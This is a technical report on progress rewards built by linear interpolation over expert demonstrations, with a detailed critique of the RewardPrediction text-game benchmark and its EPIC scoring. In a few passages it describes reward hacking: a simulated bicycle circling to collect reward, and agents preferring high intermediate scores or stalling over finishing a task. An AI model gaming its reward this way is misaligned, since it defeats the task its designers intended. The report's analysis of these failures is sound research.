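# Dense progress rewards made by linear interpolation over expert demonstrations

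## Progress rewards and how linear interpolation produces them

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. A progress reward rises as the task nears completion, so the program gets feedback at every step and not only at the end. Linear interpolation over expert demonstrations is a simple way to make such a reward. It takes a recording of an expert doing the task, marks the start 0 and the end 1, and gives each step in between a value in proportion to the time elapsed, so the halfway point gets 0.5. Researchers have applied the method to text games, software agents that operate computers, and robots. Its weakness is that the value rises steadily throughout the recording, even though work on a task can stall or go backward.

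### An agent and its reward

Suppose a program, called the *agent*, plays a text game in which it has to put a mug in a cupboard. At each step it receives an observation (a few words about the room and what it is holding) and issues a command, which may change the state of the game. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing commands. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory in which an expert completes the task. After each command the agent receives a *reward*. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the mug lands in the cupboard and 0 at every other step. A reward that comes only at success is *sparse*, and one that comes at every step is *dense*.

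The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards with later rewards counting for less. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, write the return as Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the *discount factor*, is above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.9 and no discount on the first step, an agent that puts the mug away in five steps has a return of 0.9^4, or about 0.66, while one that takes ten steps has a return of 0.9^9, or about 0.39.

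The *value* of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state onwards. With the mug in hand and three commands to go, a policy that makes no mistakes has a value of 0.9^2 = 0.81, while one that makes mistakes has a lower value in the same state. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state.

### Why sparse rewards slow learning

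If the game offers ten commands at each step and only one is right, an agent that picks at random completes a five-step sequence once in 100,000 attempts on average. Every other attempt returns zero. Müller and Kudenko point out that attempts with identical scores give the agent no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the agent may meanwhile settle into familiar behaviour that earns no reward. When the agent does succeed, it receives a single reward of 1 at the end of the sequence, with no indication of which commands mattered.

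The rarity of good actions may slow learning much more than the lateness of the reward. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved a mathematical model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward by ending up close to a target. They call the rarity of good actions spatial sparsity and the lateness of the reward temporal sparsity. When the agent's first attempts land far from the target, learning time grows roughly exponentially with the squared distance of the miss. It also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but it does not grow with the number of time steps. Late reward only adds a second phase, in which an agent that can already hit the target straightens its path.

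The model is simple. The agent commits to all its moves without seeing their results, and each time step has its own learned parameters, which Vastola and Rajan concede is unrealistic. In the mug game, length and the rarity of success also increase together, since each additional correct command required makes success ten times rarer. Even so, the result suggests that a progress reward helps mainly by giving the agent a direction when it is far from the goal, and much less by rewarding it a few steps sooner.

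Progress rewards can raise success rates substantially. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared robot policies trained with and without a learned progress reward added to the success signal, on equal training budgets. Across 40 simulated tasks, the progress reward raised average success by about 18 percentage points. On three real insertion tasks, success after 30 minutes of training was 60.0% with the progress reward and 23.3% with the sparse reward alone. The reward model learned from both time labels and setbacks marked by annotators, so these results are evidence for dense rewards in general, not for time labels alone.

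### The rule t/T

For a demonstration with T steps, linear interpolation gives step t the *time label*

r_t = t/T.

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for the expert trajectories in a benchmark of text-based tasks, and also adds random steps at the boundaries. The example below applies the rule to two demonstrations of the mug task, one faster than the other.

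| Step | Five-step demonstration | Label | Ten-step demonstration | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks to the table | 0.2 | looks in the sink | 0.1 |
| 2 | picks up the mug | 0.4 | opens a drawer | 0.2 |
| 3 | walks to the cupboard | 0.6 | closes the drawer | 0.3 |
| 4 | opens the cupboard | 0.8 | walks to the table | 0.4 |
| 5 | puts the mug inside | 1.0 | picks up the mug | 0.5 |
| 6 | | | drops the mug back on the table | 0.6 |
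| 7 | | | picks it up again | 0.7 |
| 8 | | | walks to the cupboard | 0.8 |
| 9 | | | opens the cupboard | 0.9 |
| 10 | | | puts the mug inside | 1.0 |

Each step adds 1/T to the label, which is 0.2 in the short demonstration and 0.1 in the long one. Opening the cupboard has the same effect in both, but it receives half as much credit in the longer one. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi et al., 2026) makes the general point that the label rises by H/T over any H steps, so the increase depends on the length of the demonstration but not on what happens during those steps.

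The rule therefore assumes that progress never falls and that every step contributes equally, as Zhao and colleagues state explicitly. The ten-step demonstration breaks both assumptions. Opening and closing a drawer with no mug in it does not advance the task, but still earns 0.2. Dropping the mug undoes the previous step, but earns 0.1, the same as picking it up. Real tasks often break these assumptions too. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that a robot may search, wait or align a part for a long time with little change, then suddenly complete a major subgoal.

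Zhong and Lee (2026), in *Progress Predicts Policy*, distinguish normalised time, which is the t/T rule up to a constant, from absolute time-to-go, which counts the remaining time as a negative number in a fixed unit. If the unit is one step, the short demonstration runs from −5 to 0 and the long one from −10 to 0, so each step adds 1 in both instead of half as much in the long one. But the step in which the mug is dropped still adds 1. Zhong and Lee train on both kinds of label and say that neither guarantees physical progress.

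### Why time labels are so common

People use the rule anyway because it takes almost no human work. Zhang and colleagues sort labelling methods by how much human work they need. Among the fully automatic ones, they find that the most common approach assumes later frames of a successful demonstration are closer to completion. They give no percentage, and their category is wider than t/T, since it includes methods that learn only which of two frames came later. But all the methods in it appeal for the same reason, which is that nobody has to look at the individual frames.

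The alternatives to linear interpolation take much more work. Human annotators can judge things that elapsed time doesn't show, such as whether a grip is secure, but Zhang and colleagues describe dense manual annotation as costly, subjective and hard to scale. A simulator can compute progress from the positions of objects, but those positions aren't directly available in a real kitchen. Nie and colleagues wanted only to mark where robots had stalled or lost progress, without scoring every frame. They had a language model review the recordings twice, had people who couldn't see the model's labels annotate every recording they kept, and sent disagreements to a third party.

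Time labels require only a recording, its length and the knowledge that it ended in success, so they can be made without the expert's actions. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) learns rewards from video alone, so it can use recordings of people as well as robots.

### What a reward model learns from the labels

The time label t/T can be computed only after a recording ends. During an attempt, an agent does not know the attempt's total length, T, or whether it will succeed. Researchers therefore train a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to predict the label from what the agent can observe. In *ReWiND* (2025), for instance, the network receives the video so far and an instruction, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and t/T. Training also pushes the output towards zero when the video and the instruction do not match.

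Squared error has a consequence that matters for everything built on these labels. Suppose that one observation occurs n times in the data, with labels y_1 to y_n, and that the model outputs f for it. The total error is Σ(f − y_i)². Its slope with respect to f is 2Σ(f − y_i), which is zero when f equals the mean of the labels. So a model with enough data and capacity learns

E[t/T | observation],

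the average time label of all the moments that look like this one. Some models instead predict probabilities over a set of progress bins. Nie and colleagues train theirs that way and take the expected value of the prediction, which in the ideal case comes to the same average.

In the two mug demonstrations, the agent stands at the table with empty hands and the mug in front of it at labels 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.40. It holds the mug there at labels 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, which average about 0.53. A model trained on both recordings therefore assigns a gain of 0.13 to picking up the mug and a loss of 0.13 to dropping it, even though the raw label rose when the mug fell. Averaging corrects the error because a dropped mug looks the same as one that nobody has touched. If the mug had broken on the floor, there would be no earlier moment to average with, and the error would remain.

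Averaging can also make predictions wrong when two moments look alike but belong to different stages of the task. For example, a hand may look the same when it reaches towards a drawer, four steps before the goal, and when it draws back, one step before the goal. A model that sees single frames predicts the average, 2.5 steps, for both. Liu and colleagues, who give this example, propose giving the model several recent frames so that it can tell the two apart. But if the model sees every frame from the start, it can count them, and its best prediction is then t multiplied by the expected value of 1/T, which can rise simply because time passes.

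Demonstrations also cover only the states that experts visit, and more labels of the same kind will not remove this limit. Zhong and Lee found that models trained on time labels alone ranked the states in the training demonstrations almost perfectly, but the direction in which predicted progress rose fastest agreed only weakly with what the expert did next. The labels determine the model's output along the expert's path but leave it largely unconstrained in nearby states off that path. Zhang and colleagues point out that a test on smooth, successful recordings cannot distinguish a model that measures progress from one that only tracks elapsed time.

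### Three ways to use the output

The simplest reward is the model's predicted progress at step t, p_t. *ReWiND* uses this *level reward*, which the agent receives for being in an advanced state. A *difference reward* is the change in predicted progress, p_{t+1} − p_t, which the agent receives only for moving into such a state. *Grana* (2026), a paper on long robot tasks, adds up these changes over a short run of actions and discounts the later ones. Liu and colleagues train their model to predict the change between two frames directly and add a bonus for success.

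The remaining option is *potential-based shaping*, which keeps the task's own reward and adds a term to it. Nie and colleagues use

r_t(shaped) = r_t(task) + γp_{t+1} − p_t.

For the averages worked out above, with γ = 0.9, the numbers are these.

| Event | Predicted progress | Level reward | Difference reward | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the mug | 0.40 to 0.53 | 0.53 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
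| Drops the mug | 0.53 to 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.17 |

The shaping term resembles a difference reward with a discount in an unusual place. The discount comes from a theorem that addresses an old problem with hand-designed rewards. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote a 1998 report on a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger for robots with learned progress rewards, where the agent may come to prefer high scores at intermediate steps to finishing the task.

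*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ does not change which policies are optimal. Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that assigns a number, called the potential, to each state. The result holds even if Φ is a poor measure of progress.

When the extra terms are discounted and summed over a trajectory, most of them cancel. The first two are γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0) and γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1), so the Φ(s_1) parts cancel, and so does every later potential except the last. If the last is zero, the total is −Φ(s_0), which the agent's actions can't change, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any change to the reward other than adding terms of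 this form or rescaling by a positive factor may lead to worse policies.

Müller and Kudenko state that in tasks of finite length, the potential must be zero in every terminal state. Time labels don't meet this condition on their own, because a finished demonstration has the label 1, so Nie and colleagues set the terminal potential to zero by hand. In the mug game, the average label just before the last command is 0.85, so the reward for the final step is 1 + 0 − 0.85 = 0.15. Müller and Kudenko derive their potentials from a vision-language model's preferences between images, not from time labels, and keep them below 0.9 so that the final reward stays positive.

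Under the theorem, the best policies stay the same, but how fast an agent finds them depends on the potential Φ. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, since the agent then has little left to learn. Müller and Kudenko argue that a poor potential loses some of the speed-up but does not lead the agent to a worse policy. The theorem does not cover a level reward or a difference reward that replaces the task's own reward, so a mistake in the labels can then change what the agent learns to do.

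## Random steps added to text-game demonstrations: the RewardPrediction benchmark

The expert chose every step in the mug demonstrations, so it was clear where the count should begin and end. But an agent may wander before starting a task and keep issuing commands after finishing it. Shen and colleagues imitated this in RewardPrediction, a benchmark from March 2026, by adding random steps to expert demonstrations. They then had to decide how to label the random steps.

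The benchmark tests whether a model can read the transcript of a text game and estimate, after each command, how close the task is to completion. It contains 2,454 trajectories from five games, with a label at every step. Models are scored on how closely their estimates rise and fall with the labels, as measured by EPIC distance. If a label is wrong, a model trained on it can learn the error, and a model that judges the situation correctly can score worse.

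### Building the trajectories

People supplied the WebShop demonstrations, and the games' own experts supplied the rest. The benchmark pairs each success with a failure, giving 1,227 pairs.

| Game | What the agent does | Pairs | The game's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | does household chores, such as heating food and putting it somewhere | 336 | 1 for success, otherwise 0 |
| WebShop | buys a product that fits a request | 300 | a match score at purchase |
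| BlocksWorld | restacks coloured blocks | 250 | 1 for success, otherwise 0 |
| ScienceWorld | carries out school science experiments | 191 | a score that can rise during the task |
| TextWorld | solves puzzles with keys, chests and food | 150 | 1 for success, otherwise 0 |

Shen and colleagues added zero to three random steps to the demonstrations, distributed between the beginning and end. Each expert step was given the time label t/T_expert, where T_expert is the number of expert steps, while the random steps kept the game's own reward. This was meant to teach a model the difference between an expert making progress and an agent exploring at random. The failures came from a random policy that issued commands without regard to the task.

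One pair from AlfWorld shows the result. The task is to put a hot potato on the dining table.

| Step | Successful run | Label | Random run | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | goes to a countertop and sees a potato | 0.17 | goes to a stove burner | 0.00 |
| 1 | takes the potato | 0.33 | goes to a cabinet | 0.00 |
| 2 | goes to the microwave | 0.50 | goes to a drawer | 0.00 |
| 3 | heats the potato | 0.67 | opens the drawer | 0.00 |
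| 4 | goes to the dining table | 0.83 | goes to another cabinet | 0.00 |
| 5 | puts the potato on the table | 1.00 | opens that cabinet | 0.00 |
| 6 | goes to the toaster (random step) | 1.00 | goes to the toaster | 0.00 |

The table numbers its steps from 0, but the labels count from 1, so the first expert step gets 1/6, or 0.17, and the sixth gets 6/6.

Both runs end with the same command and the same reply, in which the agent arrives at the toaster and sees nothing on it. The label is 1.00 in one run and 0.00 in the other. A model that received only the latest reply could do no better than predict the average, 0.50, which is off by 0.50 both times. To predict the labels correctly, it also needs the information that a hot potato is on a table elsewhere in the room. StateFactory, the reward-prediction method that Shen and colleagues propose, keeps a running list of relevant objects, so the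 potato stays on the list after the agent walks away. A language model that reads the whole transcript can also find the potato if it uses replies from far enough back.

### Where the count starts

Suppose three random steps come before the six expert steps. The benchmark applies the time label only to the expert steps and leaves the random steps at AlfWorld's own reward of 0. An obvious alternative is to treat all nine steps alike and label step t with t/9.

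| Step | Expert part only | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| First random step | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Second random step | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Third random step | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Goes to the countertop | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Takes the potato | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Heats the potato | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Goes to the dining table | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Puts the potato on the table | 1.00 | 1.00 |

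With whole-sequence labels, the agent's labeled progress reaches one third before it has found a potato. Each expert step is worth 0.11 instead of 0.17, and each random step is also worth 0.11. A difference reward built on these labels would therefore reward opening an empty drawer as much as heating the potato.

The whole-sequence labels also depend on how long the wandering lasted. With m random steps at the start, expert step j gets

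(m + j) / (m + T_expert)

instead of j / T_expert. Reaching the countertop gets 0.17 with no padding, 0.29 with one random step, 0.38 with two and 0.44 with three. If the four cases are equally common, a model trained with squared error will settle on their average, about 0.32, for an agent that has done one of the six things it needs to do. With the benchmark's rule the label is 0.17 every time.

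For this to work, t has to restart at the first expert step. If t ran from the start of the padded sequence while the divisor stayed at six, the trip to the countertop would get 4/6 and the last expert step would get 9/6, which is above the 1.00 for a completed task. A TextWorld example in the benchmark shows that t does restart. The agent first examines an irrelevant box, which gets 0.00. It then takes a keycard, unlocks a chest, opens it, takes out a knife and puts the knife on a board, and these five steps get 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00.

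Some random steps, unlike examining a box, would change the situation that the expert's commands rely on. In BlocksWorld, a random command might pick up a block, and the agent could not then follow an expert plan that begins by lifting a different one, because its hand would be full. A random step could also help. If one took the AlfWorld agent to the right countertop, that step would get 0, and the expert's own command to go there would then get 0.17 even though the agent was already there. The published procedure does not specify how the padding avoids such cases, or whether the expert replans after it.

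The larger limitation is that the rule works only when someone knows which steps were random. Shen and colleagues know because they added those steps, but nobody has marked the detours already in the demonstrations. The WebShop recordings of human shoppers contain many such detours. One shopper, who wants black sandals with an ankle strap, clicks through three more pages of search results before choosing a pair, and those three clicks raise the label from 0.14 to 0.57. Another opens the page for a gluten-free product (labeled 0.40), reads the description (0.60) and returns to the product page (0.80), so the same page has two different labels.

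Both shoppers acted sensibly, since the sandals were on the fourth page and the description confirmed that the food was gluten-free. But a shopper who paged through the results out of boredom would have earned the same labels, because the benchmark gives full credit for aimless steps in the original recording and none for those a program added.

### Finished tasks and pauses

Shen and colleagues describe the game's reward for the added steps as "typically zero". In the potato example, though, the trip to the toaster gets 1.00 because, they explain, it inherits the game's success signal. Both statements can be true if "typically" refers mostly to steps at the start, since a game that rewards only success gives 0 until the task is done and may keep giving 1 afterwards.

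The benchmark keeps the label at 1.00 when the agent walks to the toaster after finishing the task, so a difference reward for the walk is zero. If that step were labelled 0.00, the agent would lose a full point under a difference reward for walking away from a completed job. A model that tracked the potato would also get conflicting labels, 1.00 at one step and 0.00 at the next, although the potato was hot and on the table at both. If all seven steps were labelled t/7, putting the potato on the table would get 0.86, and the unnecessary walk that followed would get the highest label.

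That outcome depends on the random step being harmless. *VH-GPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, explains that AlfWorld judges success by whether the final state has the right object, in the right condition, in the right place. Going to the toaster changes none of these, but picking the potato up again would. An accurate progress label would then fall a little, perhaps back to 0.83, since one command would put the potato back. The game's own reward can't take that value. It can drop to 0, as if the agent had never found the potato, or stay at 1 if the software keeps a record of the earlier success, and the potato example doesn't show which would happen.

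The successful TextWorld examples stop when the game prints "The End", and the successful WebShop examples stop at the purchase. Training data from all five games would therefore show what happens after success in only some of them.

This gap matters for an agent that receives a level reward, because the label after success can affect whether the agent has a reason to finish. Suppose the agent is at the dining table with the hot potato, where the label is 0.83. If the game stops at success, putting the potato down earns 1.00 once, while standing still for ten more steps earns 8.3 before discounting. If the game continues and the finished state keeps its label of 1.00, finishing earns more than waiting at every later step.

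The benchmark adds random steps only at the start and end of a demonstration, so its padding has no examples of that sort of waiting. Keeping the game's own reward for these steps works at the start, because nothing has been achieved, and at the end if the game keeps reporting success. The same rule would fail in the middle, because it cannot represent a partly finished task that has stalled. If a random step followed the trip to the microwave and kept AlfWorld's own reward, the labels would run 0.50, 0.00, 0.67, although the agent would be holding the potato throughout. A sensible label would stay at 0.50 during the pause.

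### Failures made at random

A failed attempt is harder to label than a demonstration. An agent might find the potato, heat it, put it in the wrong place and spend the rest of the run looking for another, and t/T would not make sense as a label for such a run. Random failures avoid most of this difficulty, because an agent that chooses commands at random seldom makes progress, so a flat label is roughly right.

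Shen and colleagues describe that flat label in two ways. For the potato task, they say it is 0 at every step. Their general rule only requires that no step of a failure be labelled 1, so it would allow 0.08 or even 0.90. An example from ScienceWorld suggests why they needed the looser rule. The task is to find a living thing and put it in a yellow box. Over 13 steps, the random agent takes useless actions such as connecting air to a steel table and trying to mix a door, but it also opens a door, and its label is 0.08 from then on. The expert in the partner run also gets 0.08 for opening a door. The label is reasonable because the creature is outside and the agent has to leave the room to find it, but it means the baseline rises slightly instead of staying flat.

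To keep accidental successes out of the failures, Shen and colleagues discard any random run that overlaps with a demonstration or matches any part of one. This also removes the failures that came closest to succeeding, in which a progress estimate would have to rise and then stop or fall. For example, a random agent might take the potato, go to the microwave, heat the potato and then leave it in a drawer. That run would fail the task, but it would be discarded because three commands in a row match the demonstration.

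After filtering, the data consists mostly of expert runs and runs that achieve almost nothing. A model could do well on this data without measuring progress. It could predict from the first few commands whether the agent is competent, output 0 if not, and otherwise estimate the length of the task and count steps. This method would fail on a competent agent that gets stuck halfway, which is common in practice, but the filter has removed most runs that would reveal the problem.

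The filter can't be as strict as described. In one BlocksWorld task, the agent must rearrange a pile from red on orange on blue to red on blue on orange. The expert first lifts the red block off the orange one, then puts it down and goes on to rebuild the pile in eight steps. The random agent starts with the same command and gets the same reply, but then repeatedly puts the red block back and lifts it again until the run ends. A single command is part of a demonstration, so the rule as written should have excluded this run. Presumably the filter only excludes runs with longer matches, but Shen and colleagues give no minimum length.

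The first step is labeled 0.13 in the expert's run and 0.00 in the random one, even though the task, command and reply are the same in both. In the toaster example, a model could tell the two runs apart from earlier steps in the transcript, but here there are no earlier steps. No model can match both labels, and the best prediction under squared error is about 0.06. The 0.13 label is more accurate for both runs at this step, because the red block has to come off in any case. The random agent loses this progress one step later, when it puts the block back, so its true progress goes up and down while its label stays flat.

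### Games that already keep score

AlfWorld, BlocksWorld and TextWorld reward the agent only when it succeeds, so time labels provide intermediate rewards that these environments lack. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) already has a progress score. Each task has between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove, which add to the score and guide the agent towards a standard solution. The score moves in jumps because the subgoals are not evenly spaced.

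The benchmark's stated method uses t/T_expert, which should replace those jumps with a steady rise. The printed example, the expert run for the living-thing task, does not follow this method. Its 13 steps are shown here beside the labels that linear interpolation would have given them.

| Step | Expert's action | Label in the benchmark | t/13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks around the foundry | 0.00 | 0.08 |
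| 2 | opens the door to the outside | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 3 | goes outside | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 4 | looks around and sees a baby wolf | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 5 | focuses on the wolf | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 6 | picks it up | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 7–11 | opens three doors, crossing the kitchen and hallway | 0.75 throughout | 0.54 to 0.85 |
| 12 | enters the living room | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 13 | puts the wolf in the yellow box | 1.00 | 1.00 |

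The benchmark's labels and the 0.08 in the random run both look like the game's own score. At least some of the ScienceWorld demonstrations therefore appear to have kept that score, so a model tested on them has to predict something other than elapsed time.

Neither column is clearly better. Half of the game's score comes from one command, "focus", with which the agent declares the object it has chosen. This choice matters because focusing on the wrong object can bring a penalty of 100 points. The agent must also carry the wolf through two rooms, which earns nothing for five steps. Time labels give those steps credit, but they also give looking around the foundry as much credit as finding the wolf.

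*AgentBoard* (2024), a benchmark for language-model agents, introduces new ScienceWorld subgoals on the grounds that the uneven originals can give an agent a disproportionately low score for work that the task requires. It also notes that if several rooms have thermometers, a task has several good routes, and the same state can be at a different level of progress on each. *AgentBoard* deals with this by narrowing the task, for instance by asking the agent to freeze orange juice in the kitchen. Time labels have the same problem because they also depend on the route. Wang and colleagues note that their scripted experts show only standard solutions, such as boiling water on a stove rather than over a campfire, so the demonstrations contain no time labels for the campfire solution, even though the simulator accepts it.

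Attempts that go wrong in different ways can also get the same score. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, describe two ScienceWorld attempts that both end at 0.4. One agent never collected what it needed for the experiment, and the other collected everything but misread the result. Shen and colleagues create another case by raising final failure scores such as −100 to 0 to keep all rewards within bounds. An agent that has ruined its experiment by focusing on the wrong object then gets the same label as one that has not started.

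ScienceWorld is also the game in which waiting can be useful. Heat passes between objects over successive steps, so a pot on a lit stove gets warmer while the agent does nothing. One optional subgoal that Wang and colleagues mention is raising a substance's temperature by 10°C, which gives the agent credit for waiting if the stove is on. Time labels credit the expert's wait whether or not anything is heating up. RewardPrediction omits two tasks with some of the longest waits, growing a plant and growing fruit, because the game's scripted expert could not reliably complete them.

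In WebShop the labels do follow t/T. Shen and colleagues classify the game's own reward as dense, but *VH-GPO* gives a formula that makes it dense only in a loose sense:

s = r_type × (M_attr + M_opt + P) / (N_attr + N_opt + 1)

Here N_attr and N_opt are the numbers of attributes and options the customer requested, and M_attr and M_opt are how many of those the purchased product has. P is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and r_type, between 0 and 1, measures how well the product's type matches the request. If the customer wants two attributes and one option, and the agent buys the right type of product at an acceptable price but misses one attribute, the score is 3/4. Although the score can take many values, it stays at zero until the purchase, so it gives the agent no more guidance during the search than AlfWorld's reward does.

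Time labels supply the missing step-by-step guidance but discard the graded scores for nearly right products. Every demonstration ends in a successful purchase, so its labels rise to 1.00, and none shows progress towards a product that is only nearly right. A random shopper might buy such a product, and the rule for failures would allow that purchase a label of 0.75, but in the two printed WebShop failures the shopper never buys anything.

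## Can a reward based only on elapsed time pass the RewardPrediction test?

A program that only counts steps matches the labels of a successful run almost perfectly, but it does badly on RewardPrediction as a whole because it predicts rising progress even in runs where the agent achieves nothing. Shen and colleagues tested such a program as a baseline. It predicts t/T at step t of a T-step trajectory, whether an expert or a random policy chose the commands. Its average error was 0.540, where 0 is perfect agreement and 0.71 is no correlation.

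### What the score measures

The error is the *EPIC distance*, which the benchmark computes as

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the labels. It is 1 when plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when the plot is a falling straight line. The corresponding distances are 0, 0.71 and 1. Multiplying the predictions by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 score the same as 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. A step counter therefore doesn't need the value of T on a single run.

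EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison and comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The usual way to judge a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch the policy, which is slow and can't separate a bad reward from bad training. EPIC compares two reward functions directly. Since rescaling by a positive factor and potential-based shaping leave the best policies unchanged, neither should count as a difference. EPIC therefore removes any shaping first, by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

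R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions. It then correlates the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions.

The benchmark skips the adjustment on the basis of *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023), which showed that the adjustment makes no difference when the reward depends only on the state reached. In that case the bracket becomes γE[R] − E[R] − γE[R], which equals the constant −E[R], and adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. But time labels can depend on more than the state. The WebShop product page, for example, had a different label on each visit.

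The shortcut also means that the benchmark treats predicted progress, p(s), as the reward itself. A discounted difference reward, γp(s′) − p(s), consists entirely of shaping, so the full EPIC procedure would reduce it to zero and leave nothing to correlate. A good score shows that predicted progress is high and low in the right states, but it is weaker evidence that each change between states has the right sign, which is what matters to an agent choosing its next command.

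Gleave and colleagues found some evidence that the distance predicts training results. In a maze where a simulated point must get around a wall, two learned rewards within 0.07 of the true one produced near-expert policies, while two at 0.57 and 0.78 produced poor ones. The best RewardPrediction scores, about 0.3, fall between those groups. They also proved that a small distance limits how much return a policy can lose, provided the test data cover the transitions the policy will make. *STARC* (2023) later showed that this limit does not apply to the kind of loss that usually matters in practice, and that a large distance need not mean a large loss.

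### Counting steps on a successful run

The potato task shows that a step counter loses little of its score on a successful run. The scores in this table were calculated for this report from the printed labels; Shen and colleagues do not report them. The last column adds a failed run of the same length, labelled 0 at every step, and gives a single correlation across both runs.

| Random steps added to the six expert steps | Success alone | Success and failure together |
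|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| one at the end, labelled 1 (the printed run) | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| three at the start, labelled 0 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| three at the end, labelled 1 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| three at the end, labelled 0 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

In the printed run, the labels rise from 1/6 to 1 and then stay at 1 for the trip to the toaster, while the counter rises from 1/7 to 1. The two differ in shape only on the last step, where the counter keeps rising. Their correlation is 0.988, which gives a distance of 0.08.

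The benchmark adds at most three random steps, and even with all three, the counter's error on the successful run alone reaches only 0.17. Shen and colleagues added these steps to separate a run's length from its reward, but the labels still rise almost linearly because the steps add only a few flat labels at either end. The exception is the last row, where the label falls from 1 to 0 after the task is finished, which doesn't happen in the printed run.

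Once a failure is included, padding at the start lowers the counter's error from 0.55 to 0.48, because the labels are then 0 early in both runs, when the counter is also low.

Uneven labels don't make it much easier to detect a reward that only counts steps, either. In the ScienceWorld run with the baby wolf, the label jumps and then stalls, but counting steps still gets a distance of 0.23.

### How the failures enter the score

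Shen and colleagues say that they average the distance over all trajectories, but the distance is undefined for a failure labelled 0 at every step. It is based on correlation, which divides by the standard deviation of the labels, and that is zero here. They don't explain how they handle these runs, although failures make up half of the data.

The reported results rule out the simplest ways of scoring such failures. If each failure counted as a distance of 1, no method could average below 0.5 on AlfWorld, but several do, and the best reaches 0.178. If the correlation were treated as zero, each failure would count as 0.71 and the lowest possible average would be about 0.35, still above the best score. If the failures were left out, the step counter would score well under 0.2 on labels like the printed ones, but its actual AlfWorld score is 0.532.

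Correlating each success together with its failure does fit. The potato pair gives a distance of 0.55. For an unpadded success of n steps and a flat failure of the same length, the step counter's correlation is √((n − 1)/(5n + 1)), so its distance is between 0.53 and 0.56 whenever n is at least 4. Pooling all the runs from a game would give similar distances. Either way, nearly all of the step counter's error comes from the failures.

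A later family of distances avoids the undefined case. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses one in which a trivial reward (one that favours no policy over any other) is always 0.5 away from a non-trivial reward.

If the runs were scored together, a model that only recognises a competent player would do well. Predicting 1 at every step of the successful potato run and 0 at every step of the failed one gives a distance of 0.29, about the same as StateFactory's 0.285 on AlfWorld. Predicting progress from the step count in the successful run and 0 in the failed one gives 0.05. StateFactory works quite differently, but a score near 0.3 isn't enough to show that a model follows the task.

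An experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows what kind of data would make the test harder. They built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it performed terribly, but its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random runs and almost zero on expert runs, because both kinds of run rarely reached that spot. The distance rose to 0.397 on runs that switched between the expert and the random policy, because the expert moved the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it off course. RewardPrediction has no such mixed runs apart from its short padding.

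### What the other methods scored

Shen and colleagues compared the step counter with trained reward models, with language models asked to judge progress, and with StateFactory. The two rows for models trained on one game are averages calculated for this report from the paper's results.

| Method | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
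| Step counter | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| Trained on the same game | 0.212 | 0.305 | 0.242 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 0.287 |
| Trained on one other game | 0.573 | 0.574 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.564 | 0.600 |
| Trained on all five games | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
| Language-model judge | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |

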